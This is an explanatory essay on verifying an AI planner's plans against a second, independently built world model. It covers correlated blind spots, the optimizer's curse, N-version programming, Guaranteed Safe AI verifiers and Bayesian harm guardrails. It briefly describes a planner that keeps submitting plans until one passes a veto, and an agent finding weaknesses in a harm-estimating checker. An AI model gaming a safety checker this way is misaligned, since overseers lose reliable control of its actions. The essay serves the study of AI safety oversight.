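# Checking an AI planner's plans against an independent world model

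## What it means to check a plan against a second world model

A planner is the part of a robot or other AI system that decides what to do by comparing possible courses of action before taking any of them. It compares them using a world model, a program that predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. Engineers write some world models by hand, for instance as a map plus equations of motion, while others are trained on recordings of what happened after past actions. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes a world model in general terms as an internal representation that a system can use to interpret its surroundings and anticipate how they may change. The planner runs many candidate sequences of actions through the model, scores the predicted outcomes and keeps the sequence with the best score as its plan.

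A fault in a planner's world model can cause the planner to rate a bad plan highly and choose it. One proposed remedy is to run the finished plan through a second, separately built world model and compare the two models' predictions. The planning model is the one whose predictions were used to select the plan, and the checking model is the one used to evaluate the finished plan. A check is an own-model check if the planning model is also the checking model, and an independent check if the checking model was built separately, although the word "independent" is often used too loosely.

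### A route through a glass door

A robot that carries parcels around a warehouse might plan with a model trained on months of camera recordings from a building without glass doors. If the company moves the robot to a new site where a closed glass door blocks the shortest route from the shelves to the packing bench, the robot's camera will show the floor continuing beyond the glass. The model cannot represent something both transparent and solid, so it will predict that a robot driving forward will pass through the doorway.

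Suppose the route through the glass door is 40 metres long and the detour is 70. The planner deducts one point per metre and 1,000 points for a predicted collision. The route through the door scores −40 and the detour scores −70, so the planner picks the route through the door.

An engineer now replays the plan in the planning model. The display shows a clear corridor and a robot arriving at the bench after 40 metres. The planner chose this route because the same model predicted no collision along it, so the replay just computes that prediction again. If the model had predicted a crash, the plan would have scored about −1,040 and the planner would have chosen the detour.

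Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, make the same point about self-driving cars. Engineers can add a guard, a simple program that checks each driving decision, and build it to a very high standard. But the guard simulates the proposed action in the car's own model of the road, so an error in that model carries over into the guard's verdict.

A replay is still useful. Many planners search in coarse steps to save time, and a slower, finer replay can show that the path clips a corner. A replay that starts from a fresh camera image can reveal a pallet left in the aisle since the search began. A person who knows the building may also look at the display and point out that there is a door there, but that correction comes from the person's knowledge of the building, which is a kind of second model.

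In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot through nine scenes with glass walls, doors and partitions, mapping them with a laser scanner. Laser light can pass through glass, so panes were missing from the map. In two of the scenes shown in the paper, the robot's planned path crossed a real pane.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a second team builds a checking model for the warehouse robot, using a different network design but the same camera recordings. This model can reveal a programming error in the planning model, or a chance flaw from training, such as a poor prediction of how the robot turns on a ramp. But it will very probably miss the planning model's mistake about the glass door, because no recording shows a robot stopped by glass. At best, it might flag the reflections on the glass as unfamiliar.

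The second team could instead use the same camera but train its model on images from buildings full of glass. In *RGB versus Early-Fusion RGB-D Glass Segmentation*, Amasiatu and Ameen trained a network on about 2,000 images with the glass marked in each, then ran it on a small robot with an ordinary colour camera. The network triggered a stop in all five runs towards glass and raised no false glass alarm in five runs without glass. Ten runs in one laboratory are weak evidence about reliability, but they show that a colour image can contain the information needed to stop for glass, and that a model trained without images of glass could still fail to use that information.

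Adding a different kind of sensor is the more expensive change, and it helps only if the sensor detects what the camera model missed. A laser scanner would be a poor choice for the warehouse because, according to *TOPGN* (2024), most of its light passes through a transparent obstacle, and at certain angles less than a tenth returns to the sensor. Depth cameras have similar trouble. When Amasiatu and Ameen gave their network raw depth readings alongside the colour image, the network triggered a stop in three of the five glass runs instead of all five, and a separate distance-based stop ended the other two.

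Sound bounces off glass. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone with an ultrasound sensor. Its developers used a course with walls of clear plastic film to demonstrate the sensor's advantage over light-based sensing. However, *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that ultrasonic, polarization and thermal sensors add hardware and cost, and often lack the density or speed that real-time navigation needs. Some designers therefore combine sensors. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) reviews systems in which a depth camera finds a window's frame and an ultrasonic reading inside the frame confirms the pane.

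The most drastic change is to do without a model and drive the route slowly with a soft bumper. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass*, built a drone that does something close to this. Its camera software marks surfaces that might be glass, and the drone touches them with a pair of flexible sensors weighing 3.3 grams each. One touch confirms and locates the pane; if no touch registers, the software removes the mark. The drone touches only marked surfaces, whereas a trial of the whole warehouse route would hit the door even if nobody had thought of glass. But a trial tests the route on only one occasion, and a door that is open at nine in the morning may be shut at five. For some plans, the first failure in a trial would also cause the harm that the check was meant to prevent.

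### Four sources of error

The glass door is a missing feature, something that matters but that the planner's model doesn't represent. A checking model can catch this error only if it represents the feature and its inputs contain some evidence of it. If the checking model works from the planner's own map, and the map doesn't show the door, its knowledge of glass won't help.

A model can also have wrong dynamics, meaning that it represents the right things but mispredicts what an action does to them. The warehouse robot's model might have learned braking distances from an unloaded robot and then applied them to one carrying 200 kilograms. A second model is most useful for this kind of fault. If it has separately measured braking data, it can catch the error even when it uses the same camera images and the same definition of a collision, provided the inputs include the load's weight.

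An experiment with hot wax suggests how the two faults can mix. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety program, trained inside a learned world model, was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. When the world model had received only colour images, the program failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With colour and infrared images, it lifted the pan in all 20. The researchers then tried a model that used only colour images during operation but had been trained to predict infrared images as well. With this model, the program also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than with the infrared camera and at more variable temperatures. The most likely explanation is that the model learned from the extra training data what lifting does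 to a hot pan, while only the infrared camera could show how hot the pan was at that moment. Kim and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their experiments cannot separate the effect of a better representation of the scene from that of better predictions of what actions do.

A wrong reading of the present situation, such as the temperature of the pan at that moment, is a third class of error. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked hard and standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the operator, Starship Technologies, said the robot had misread the light because of the lighting conditions at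 night, a lit-up advert and the way the signals for pedestrians and vehicles lined up. A checking model that started from the same misread signal could have predicted a safe crossing even if it modelled buses well. It would need to interpret the camera image itself to catch the error, and if glare had spoiled the image, it would need its own camera or another source for the state of the light.

Finally, the specification of what counts as harm can be wrong. Suppose the warehouse planner loses points for collisions but none for parking in front of a fire exit. Two world models may both correctly predict that the robot will stop there, and both will pass the plan, so better prediction would not help. Zou observes that safety constraints and operating assumptions are often outside the world model. A second model catches this error only if it comes with its own specification, which in practice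 means that somebody else has listed the harms.

### Independence as a list of respects

Two world models can differ in some respects and match in others, so the question of whether they are independent has no useful yes-or-no answer. Each thing they share allows a particular kind of mistake to appear in both.

| What the two models share | A mistake that can then pass both |
|---|---|
| Training data | A situation absent from the recordings, such as a closed glass door |
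| Method | A weakness of one network design or training procedure, such as losing thin objects |
| Sensors and other live inputs | Anything the sensor does not register, or a misread starting position |
| Builders | A team's unspoken assumption, such as that warehouse doors are made of steel |
| Specification | A harm that nobody listed, such as a blocked fire exit |

A claim that two world models are independent is therefore useful only if it specifies in which respects they are independent. If the second model has a different network but relies on the same recordings and the same camera, an engineer should expect it to be no help with glass. Having different builders also provides less independence than it suggests if both teams took the same courses and used the same public dataset.

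Nuclear engineers have long used lists like this, because a reactor's backup systems are of little use if one defect disables them all. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for staff who review digital reactor controls, lists three conditions under which redundant systems may fail together: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies or interactions. It also mentions a published method for giving a system's diversity a numerical score, but warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the sole basis for calling diversity adequate. The same caution applies to world models. Two models may differ in four respects out of five, but if the fifth is a shared sensor that does not register glass, both will miss a glass door and the check will not stop the robot from driving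 into it.

### Uses of a second verdict

Designers have to decide what happens once the checking model has judged a plan. The simplest arrangement is a veto, in which the robot drops any plan that the checking model predicts will cause harm and falls back on something safe, such as standing still. A veto can go wrong if the checker approves a bad plan (a false acceptance) or rejects a good one (a false alarm).

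Kim and colleagues measured both missed spills and needless vetoes in a second task, in which the arm tipped an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They set the veto thresholds so that each of two world models would let through roughly 12% of spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, each model let through 14%. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the colour-only model blocked the motion in 82% of trials, and the model with an added touch sensor blocked it in 40%. A checking model with poor inputs can therefore be made as safe as a good one, but it blocks more harmless motions, so the robot gets less done.

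Guo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their glass maps. One camera-only method marked 98% of the glass within two metres of the robot, but it also wrongly marked about 290 cubic metres of free space as occupied at any given moment. The panoramic version of their own system marked 89% of the glass and wrongly marked about 15 cubic metres. The camera-only method's false obstacles would make it impractical in a warehouse.

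Voting makes sense with three or more models. If only two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A majority vote also doesn't protect against a blind spot that most of the models share. For example, two camera models that don't represent glass will outvote an ultrasonic model that detected a glass door.

Designers can also have the checking model return a score, such as a probability of collision, which the planner adds to its own score. This gives the planner more information than a yes or no. However, the planner then searches for plans that do well under both models, so it may settle on one that the checking model overrates. The same thing happens more slowly with a veto if the planner keeps submitting new plans until one passes.

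The system can also ask a person to resolve the disagreement. If one model predicts a clear corridor and the other predicts an obstacle at 22 metres, it can ask whether there is a door there. That suits a warehouse planning tomorrow's routes, but a car at highway speed has no time to wait for an answer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest an automatic intermediate response for cars. In their example, the main driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, and an emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety system with its own, simpler model could treat the object as a possible hazard earlier, and the car would change lanes.

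### The precedent in software

In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis applied the same remedy to software by introducing N-version programming. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the finished system runs all the versions and compares their outputs or takes a vote. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that working separately would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two versions, and later experiments tested this. The versions differ in builders and often in method, but they share a specification, so an error in it carries over to all of them.

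Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems with a single one, but they add that it is difficult to show that diversity helps in a particular case and to estimate by how much. For a planner and its checking model, this means finding out how often the second model catches what the first one missed, and what both of them miss. A list of differences between the two models doesn't answer either question.

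## Proposals for a separate checking model

The most ambitious proposals for a separate checking model come from researchers who worry about AI systems far more capable than a warehouse robot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs that judge an AI system's output using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that tries to show that the output meets the specification according to the world model. The output takes effect only if the verifier succeeds.

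### From a proposed route to a certificate

For the warehouse robot, people would first agree on a limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone on each trip. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public deliberate over such limits. Engineers would then write a world model containing the floor plan, the robot's braking behaviour and the possible movements of people in the aisles. The planner, which can be any kind of AI, submits a route, and the verifier calculates whether the risk under the model stays below the limit. If it does, the verifier issues a certificate that outsiders can check, and the robot sets off. Otherwise, the robot stays where it is or the planner tries another route.

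The model can allow for a range of behaviour, such as a step in any direction at up to two metres per second, instead of predicting exactly what each worker will do. The verifier must then show that the route is safe for every behaviour in that range. This is easier for an auditor to understand than a learned model of human behaviour, but it causes false alarms, because a robot that must be safe against every possible step will often wait for people who would not have moved.

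Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a monitor that runs while the system operates and compares incoming observations with the world model. If the observations don't match the model, a simple backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Switching everything off isn't always an option, because a car at speed, for example, still has to be steered.

### What a proof covers

A certificate is a proof about the model. If the floor plan omits the glass door, the verifier can correctly prove that the 40-metre route is collision-free in the model, but the robot will still hit the glass.

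Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this gap. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, the plan will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and only 37% for 1,000. The formula also needs a trustworthy value for ε, which the proof can't supply. Engineers who had tested their model only in buildings without glass would measure a low error rate, but that rate wouldn't reflect how often the model is wrong about glass doors.

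The guarantee therefore depends on who builds the world model and who inspects it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The warehouse examples here are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A network that turns camera images directly into steering |
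| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people wrote | A program that proposes floor plans and should rate the architect's own drawing as likely |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | A floor plan and motion equations that engineers have checked line by line |
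| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Braking equations derived from mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never commands more than one metre per second |

Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems with a well-understood environment. For anything as complicated as an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to help. They suggest, among other things, having language models write the world model as a readable program that experts could inspect. They expect predictive accuracy to be among the main difficulties.

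Their definition requires a world model that people can trust, but not a second one. They even describe planning programs that could verify themselves by searching a formal model for a plan that reaches the goal and meets the specification. That would be an own-model check, so any protection against the model's errors has to come from the people who audited it or from monitoring once the robot is moving. An auditor who had walked through the warehouse would probably notice that the door was missing from the model, though one who had only read the code might not.

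### How much the checker has to know

An obvious objection is that a checking model good enough to judge novel plans would be as hard to build as the planner. A planner that designs new drugs or runs a supply chain affects the world in ways that only a very good model could predict. People who could write that model would already have solved much of the planner's problem, and they might not be able to audit one written by an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They doubt anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and say such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

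They reply that the checking model needs only enough detail to check plans against the specification. To check whether the robot will hit someone, it must include positions, speeds and braking distances, but not which parcels are urgent. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

The chess comparison also shows a limit of the reply. Rejecting an illegal move takes only the rules and little computation. The same rules determine whether a legal move loses the game, but finding out can take as much search as playing well. Checking that a plan "hits nobody in the next ten seconds" is more like checking that a move is legal, while checking that it "does no harm to customers over the next year" is more like working out who wins. Dalrymple and colleagues propose applications that range just as widely, from machines that nobody can log in to without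 the right credentials to an AI that stabilises the climate.

They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be predicting the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI that needs checking. They further argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write them down, although they could still be false.

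### The British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA originally set out to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks from other AI agents.

The programme has since changed its plans. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. His successor, Ammann, says in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for that work has gone into software tools for modelling and proof. She also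 considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme will end in late 2027.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now gives priority to cybersecurity, and the agency's *Funded projects* page shows a rolling call for work in that area. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for systems that act on the physical world, though existing projects will run to completion. The team on one of those projects interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how the chain works.

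This makes the programme less informative about planners, because the world model used to check a piece of software can be little more than a list of permitted inputs and of things an attacker can do. The results should show how easily AI can produce proofs, but they will provide much less evidence about whether a separately built model of a warehouse catches the planner's mistakes.

### Many hypotheses instead of one model

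In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take a different approach to the problem of a wrong world model. Their checker keeps many candidate models, or hypotheses, and gives each a weight. The starting weights, chosen in advance, are called the prior. After each observation, the checker multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Hypotheses that predict well therefore gain weight.

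Suppose that after months of observations the warehouse checker has three hypotheses about the 40-metre route:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Predicted chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| The doorway is open | 90% | 0.1% |
| A glass door closes the doorway | 8% | 95% |
| The floor is wet and the robot will skid into a shelf | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average of the predictions is about 9.5%, so a checker with a 10% limit would approve the route. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee that outvotes the one member with the right theory, because nobody knows which member that is. They propose following the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

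To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the checker ranks them by weight and chooses a fraction α. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. With α at 5%, the checker keeps the glass door hypothesis, because 8% is more than 5% of 98%, and drops the wet floor hypothesis, because 2% is less than 5% of 100%. The highest probability of harm predicted by any remaining hypothesis is 95%, so the checker rejects the route.

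The guarantee also involves δ, the chance of failure that the designer will accept. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every moment and for every action:

*chance of harm under the true hypothesis ≤ highest chance of harm under any retained hypothesis*

The proof relies on observations rarely reducing the true hypothesis's weight by much. Bengio and colleagues show that this weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior value. As long as it stays above that level, it exceeds α and the checker keeps the true hypothesis, so the most pessimistic retained hypothesis is at least as pessimistic as the true one.

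The drawback is that the check becomes more cautious. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of 1% and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05%. The list would then include the wet floor again, along with many less likely dangers, and any one of them could block the route.

Bengio and colleagues tested their checker in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a set threshold. With a small α, the checker blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With α close to one, explosions were frequent. At middle values, the cautious rule sometimes did slightly better than the plain weighted average and sometimes slightly worse. Even a checker that knew the true hypothesis allowed many explosions when it permitted a risk of up to 10% per action, because 25 actions that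 each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

### A missing hypothesis

The checker in the game started with all 1,024 possible hypotheses, including the true one, so the game could not show what happens when every hypothesis omits something important. In the glass door example, the outcome depends on whether someone has listed glass as a possibility.

Suppose one hypothesis says that some doorways contain glass, but all the recordings come from buildings without any. If it predicts the recordings as well as the hypothesis that no doorways do, the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. The checker can therefore still reject the route, which is an advantage over a single network trained on the same recordings.

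If no hypothesis allows for transparent solids, the true hypothesis has a prior weight of zero and the guarantee no longer applies. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations from an unchanging source, the weight then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness is measured over predictions of all the observations together, so a hypothesis can be excellent on shelves, ramps and pallets and completely wrong about a glass door. More recordings from buildings without glass would only increase the weight the checker gives that hypothesis.

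The group's later proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), addresses where the hypotheses should come from. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One component would generate theories about causes and effects, and another would use them to estimate the probability of any given event. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. It would apply a stricter limit when the estimate was uncertain.

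Bengio and colleagues say that such a system might never come up with the right theory. They compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system all the theories that human scientists have already proposed. That would cover glass doors, which people already know about, but it would help less with a plan whose side effects nobody has thought about.

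Bengio and colleagues plan to build the short-term version by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which means training it further for this task. If the planner is also a language model, as in the agents that other researchers are now fitting with world-model guardrails, both may have learned the same errors from the same text. The long-term version would be trained from scratch and would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that it is true. That could keep the checker from repeating a common falsehood, but it would still have no evidence about things that nobody wrote down.

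Repeated proposals are a risk here, as with any veto. Bengio and colleagues list this risk among the open problems in their 2024 paper, because a neural network that estimates harm will have weaknesses that an agent can find.

### Assurance for the car's own model

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the traditional engineering of critical systems, in which developers must understand how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with each of them. A self-driving car's model of the road doesn't meet that standard, because it comes from neural networks that interpret camera and laser images. A guard that relies on this model inherits its errors, so they argue that engineers must either assure the model or give the guard another one that they can assure.

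Automatic emergency braking is an example of a guard with its own model. A simple sensor such as radar measures what is ahead, and a few equations of vehicle motion determine when to brake. US rules will require automatic emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can provide strong assurance for such a system within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at under 80 miles per hour. The system illustrates the argument for narrow properties, because it doesn't have to determine whether the object ahead is a cardboard box or a concrete block.

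But an emergency brake that relies on a crude model can intervene badly. It may brake when the main driving system was already planning to steer around the obstacle, or brake hard enough to cause a rear-end collision. The intermediate safety system from Bloomfield and Rushby's cardboard-box example is meant to make such interventions rarer. Its learned model can't be assured as strongly as the crude one, but it only has to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake, which remains responsible for safety.

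In the long run, they would prefer to make the main model itself trustworthy. Most perception software works backwards from an image to the objects that caused it, an approach they consider inherently error-prone. They recommend that the model instead predict what the sensors should register next, and that the software correct the model whenever the prediction is wrong. A large error, such as when an obstacle appears unexpectedly, would trigger slower reasoning or a switch to an alternative model.

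In its basic form this is an own-model check that uses fresh sensor data. It should work well when the model's dynamics are wrong. If the loaded warehouse robot takes longer to brake than predicted, the discrepancy shows up the first time it slows down, probably well before it causes an accident. Glass is harder to detect, because the camera image may match the prediction, apart from a few reflections, until the robot hits the pane. The run-time monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues propose has the same weakness.

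### Separate subsystems and driving rules

Driving companies have developed both separate perception systems and rule-based safety layers. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, has described a car with two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and laser scanners, that each build their own model of the surroundings. The subsystems differ in their sensors and training data, but they come from the same company and use largely the same criteria for what counts as a hazard.

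Mobileye researchers also published a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. One rule sets a minimum following distance for the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes more gently. For example, if both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second before braking at 4 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of about 58 metres. Software can check a learned planner's output against such a rule almost instantly.

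The rule provides a separate specification and a separate, very simple model of motion, but it still depends on the perception system for the distance to the car in front. A rule-based layer is therefore a good defence against a planner that follows too closely, but it can't protect against an obstacle that the perception system has missed, such as a stopped lorry. NVIDIA has described a similar pairing, in which conventional safety software runs alongside a learned driving system. The protection again depends on which sensor readings and perception results the two share.

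Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a driving system designed to handle conditions its designers didn't expect. The main system follows a ranked set of rules in specified scenarios, while monitors check whether the assumptions behind those scenarios still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over with a shorter list of safety rules and a world model that assumes less about the road. For example, the backup system would take over in an unexpected snowstorm if a monitor could recognise snow.

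If two separate subsystems in a car each miss a hazard once in 10,000 hours, both should miss one together only once in 100 million hours, provided that their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues attach the same condition to their own version of this calculation. A low crash rate for the whole car wouldn't show that the failures are independent, since it also depends on where and how the car drives. To check for independence, engineers would need records of the hazards that each subsystem missed.

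## What probability theory says about two fallible models

Two models' failures are statistically independent if a failure of one leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. Using separate teams and separate code doesn't guarantee this. Probability theory can't determine how often a particular pair of models will fail together, but it shows what that rate depends on. It also shows why checking plans is harder than the checking model's average accuracy suggests, because the model receives the plans that the planning model rated highest.

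### The best-looking of many plans

Suppose the warehouse planner compares ten routes that each have a true cost of 60 points. The planning model's errors in estimating these costs are normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of 10 points. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, which will be about 44.6 points on average. The model therefore underestimates the chosen route's cost by an average of 15.4 points, or 1.54 standard deviations, even though its estimate for any given route is right on average.

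*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. A company that always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if its estimates are unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that holds for any unbiased estimates, whether or not they are normally distributed. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. The model must therefore overrate the chosen plan by at least as much as it overrates the truly best one, and its error on the truly best one averages zero.

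An engineer now gives the winning route to a checking model whose errors have the same spread as the planning model's. Let r be the correlation between the two models' errors on the same plan, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If the errors are jointly normal, the checking model's expected error is r times the planning model's error, so it overrates the winner of ten by 1.54r on average.

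| Plans compared | Planning model overrates the winner by | Checking model, r = 0 | Checking model, r = 0.6 | Checking model, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 1.94 | 2.92 |

At r = 0.6, the checking model's estimate for the winner of ten routes averages about 51 points, 6 points above the planning model's. Two such models typically differ by about 9 points on any route, so this gap gives the engineer little reason for suspicion. A longer search makes the check less reliable. After a search of 1,000 routes, the checking model overestimates the winner by more than the planning model does after a search of ten.

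These figures assume that all the plans are equally good, which is the worst case. If three options are one standard deviation apart in true value, the overrating falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and at two standard deviations it falls to 0.21. The figures of 0.54 and 0.21 come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, so the overrating shrinks much more slowly than they first reported.

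The figures also rest on the assumption that a model's errors on different plans are unrelated. If the planning model overrates every route by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the search picks the same route it would have picked without the error. Errors shared between plans therefore weaken the optimizer's curse. When the two models share errors, the curse also affects the check's estimate of the chosen plan.

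In another respect, the figures probably understate the problem, because a blind spot produces rare, very large errors rather than errors that follow a bell curve. Suppose one candidate route in 1,000 passes through a closed glass door that the planning model doesn't represent. A search of ten routes has a 1% chance of including such a route, and a search of 1,000 has a 63% chance. When the search does include one, the planner will often pick it, since a route through a closed door tends to look short.

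### Remedies for chance errors

The zeros in the table suggest an easy remedy, which is to choose the plan with one set of data and evaluate it with another. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt applied this to Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from experience how much each action is worth. Ordinary Q-learning estimates an action's worth by adding its immediate reward to the highest estimate among the actions that could follow. That highest estimate is usually too high, and the error feeds into later estimates.

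Van Hasselt demonstrated the problem with a simulated roulette table offering 170 bets and the option to stop playing for $0. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of learning, one version of Q-learning still valued every bet at more than $22. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experiences, and uses one to pick the best next action and the other to value it. Its estimates approached the true values much faster than Q-learning's.

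Van Hasselt also proved that the second set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen action's value, though this value can be lower than the best action's because the first set may have picked the wrong action. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) calls overestimation pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms, the trial-and-error methods that include Q-learning.

The two sets of estimates come from the same method, builder and roulette table, and differ only in the spins used, which is enough to make their chance errors independent. Engineers could get the same benefit with little effort by splitting the warehouse recordings in half and training a model on each. But neither half shows glass doors, so r would be close to 1 for them.

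Smith and Winkler's own remedy needs only one model. The planner treats each estimate as noisy evidence and moves it towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose true route costs have a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10, and the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The best correction then halves the distance from 60, so an estimate of 44 becomes 52. Choosing by corrected estimates removes the curse, provided the assumed distributions are right. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where a decision-maker would get these distributions.

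If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their order, and the planner picks the same route with a more realistic estimate for it. The correction can change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. For example, a favourable estimate for an aisle that appears in only three recordings should move further towards the average than one for an aisle that the robot uses every day. This is a worthwhile check on the planner's own model, but someone has to know where the model is unreliable. A person who didn't know about the glass door wouldn't have marked that route as uncertain.

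### Situations that are hard for both models

Comparing estimated costs makes sense when errors vary in degree. When a model either detects a hazard or misses it, a theory from N-version programming is more useful. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee asked how often two separately written programs should be expected to fail on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee imagine the population of programs that teams might write from one specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. For world models, θ(x) is the proportion that would miss the hazard in situation x. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the two versions are separate random draws from this population and that situations arrive at random with fixed frequencies.

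For any one situation, the chance that both versions fail is then θ(x) times θ(x). Averaging over all situations gives:

*chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ*

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between situations. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every situation that can occur is equally hard. Two versions from the same population will therefore, on average, fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if their builders had no contact.

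Suppose each model misses half the hazards in the hardest 1% of situations and 0.1% of hazards elsewhere. In a million situations with one hazard each, 10,000 are hard, and each model misses 5,000 of those hazards. It misses another 990 in the easy situations, for an overall rate of 0.6%. If failures were independent, the two models would miss about 36 of the same hazards. Instead, they both miss a quarter of the hazards in the hard situations, or 2,500, plus about one elsewhere.

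The second model thus misses 42% of the hazards that the first missed, although it misses only 0.6% overall. This is because a miss by the first model is evidence that the situation is hard. Five in six of its misses come from the hard 1% of situations, where the second model misses half the hazards.

The gap between the formula and simple multiplication depends on how uneven the difficulty is. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, equally likely condition. Both coins land tails 26% of the time, compared with the 25% that independence predicts. Difficulty is seldom this even in safety engineering, because a model good enough to deploy handles almost everything and fails mostly in a few kinds of situation.

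Adding more versions helps less than expected for the same reason. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single version fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs, and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed under the uneven difficulties Eckhardt and Lee assumed. Adding versions can even make failure more likely. If 60% of possible models miss a glass door, a majority of three randomly chosen models will miss it with probability 65%, and a majority of a very large number will almost certainly miss it.

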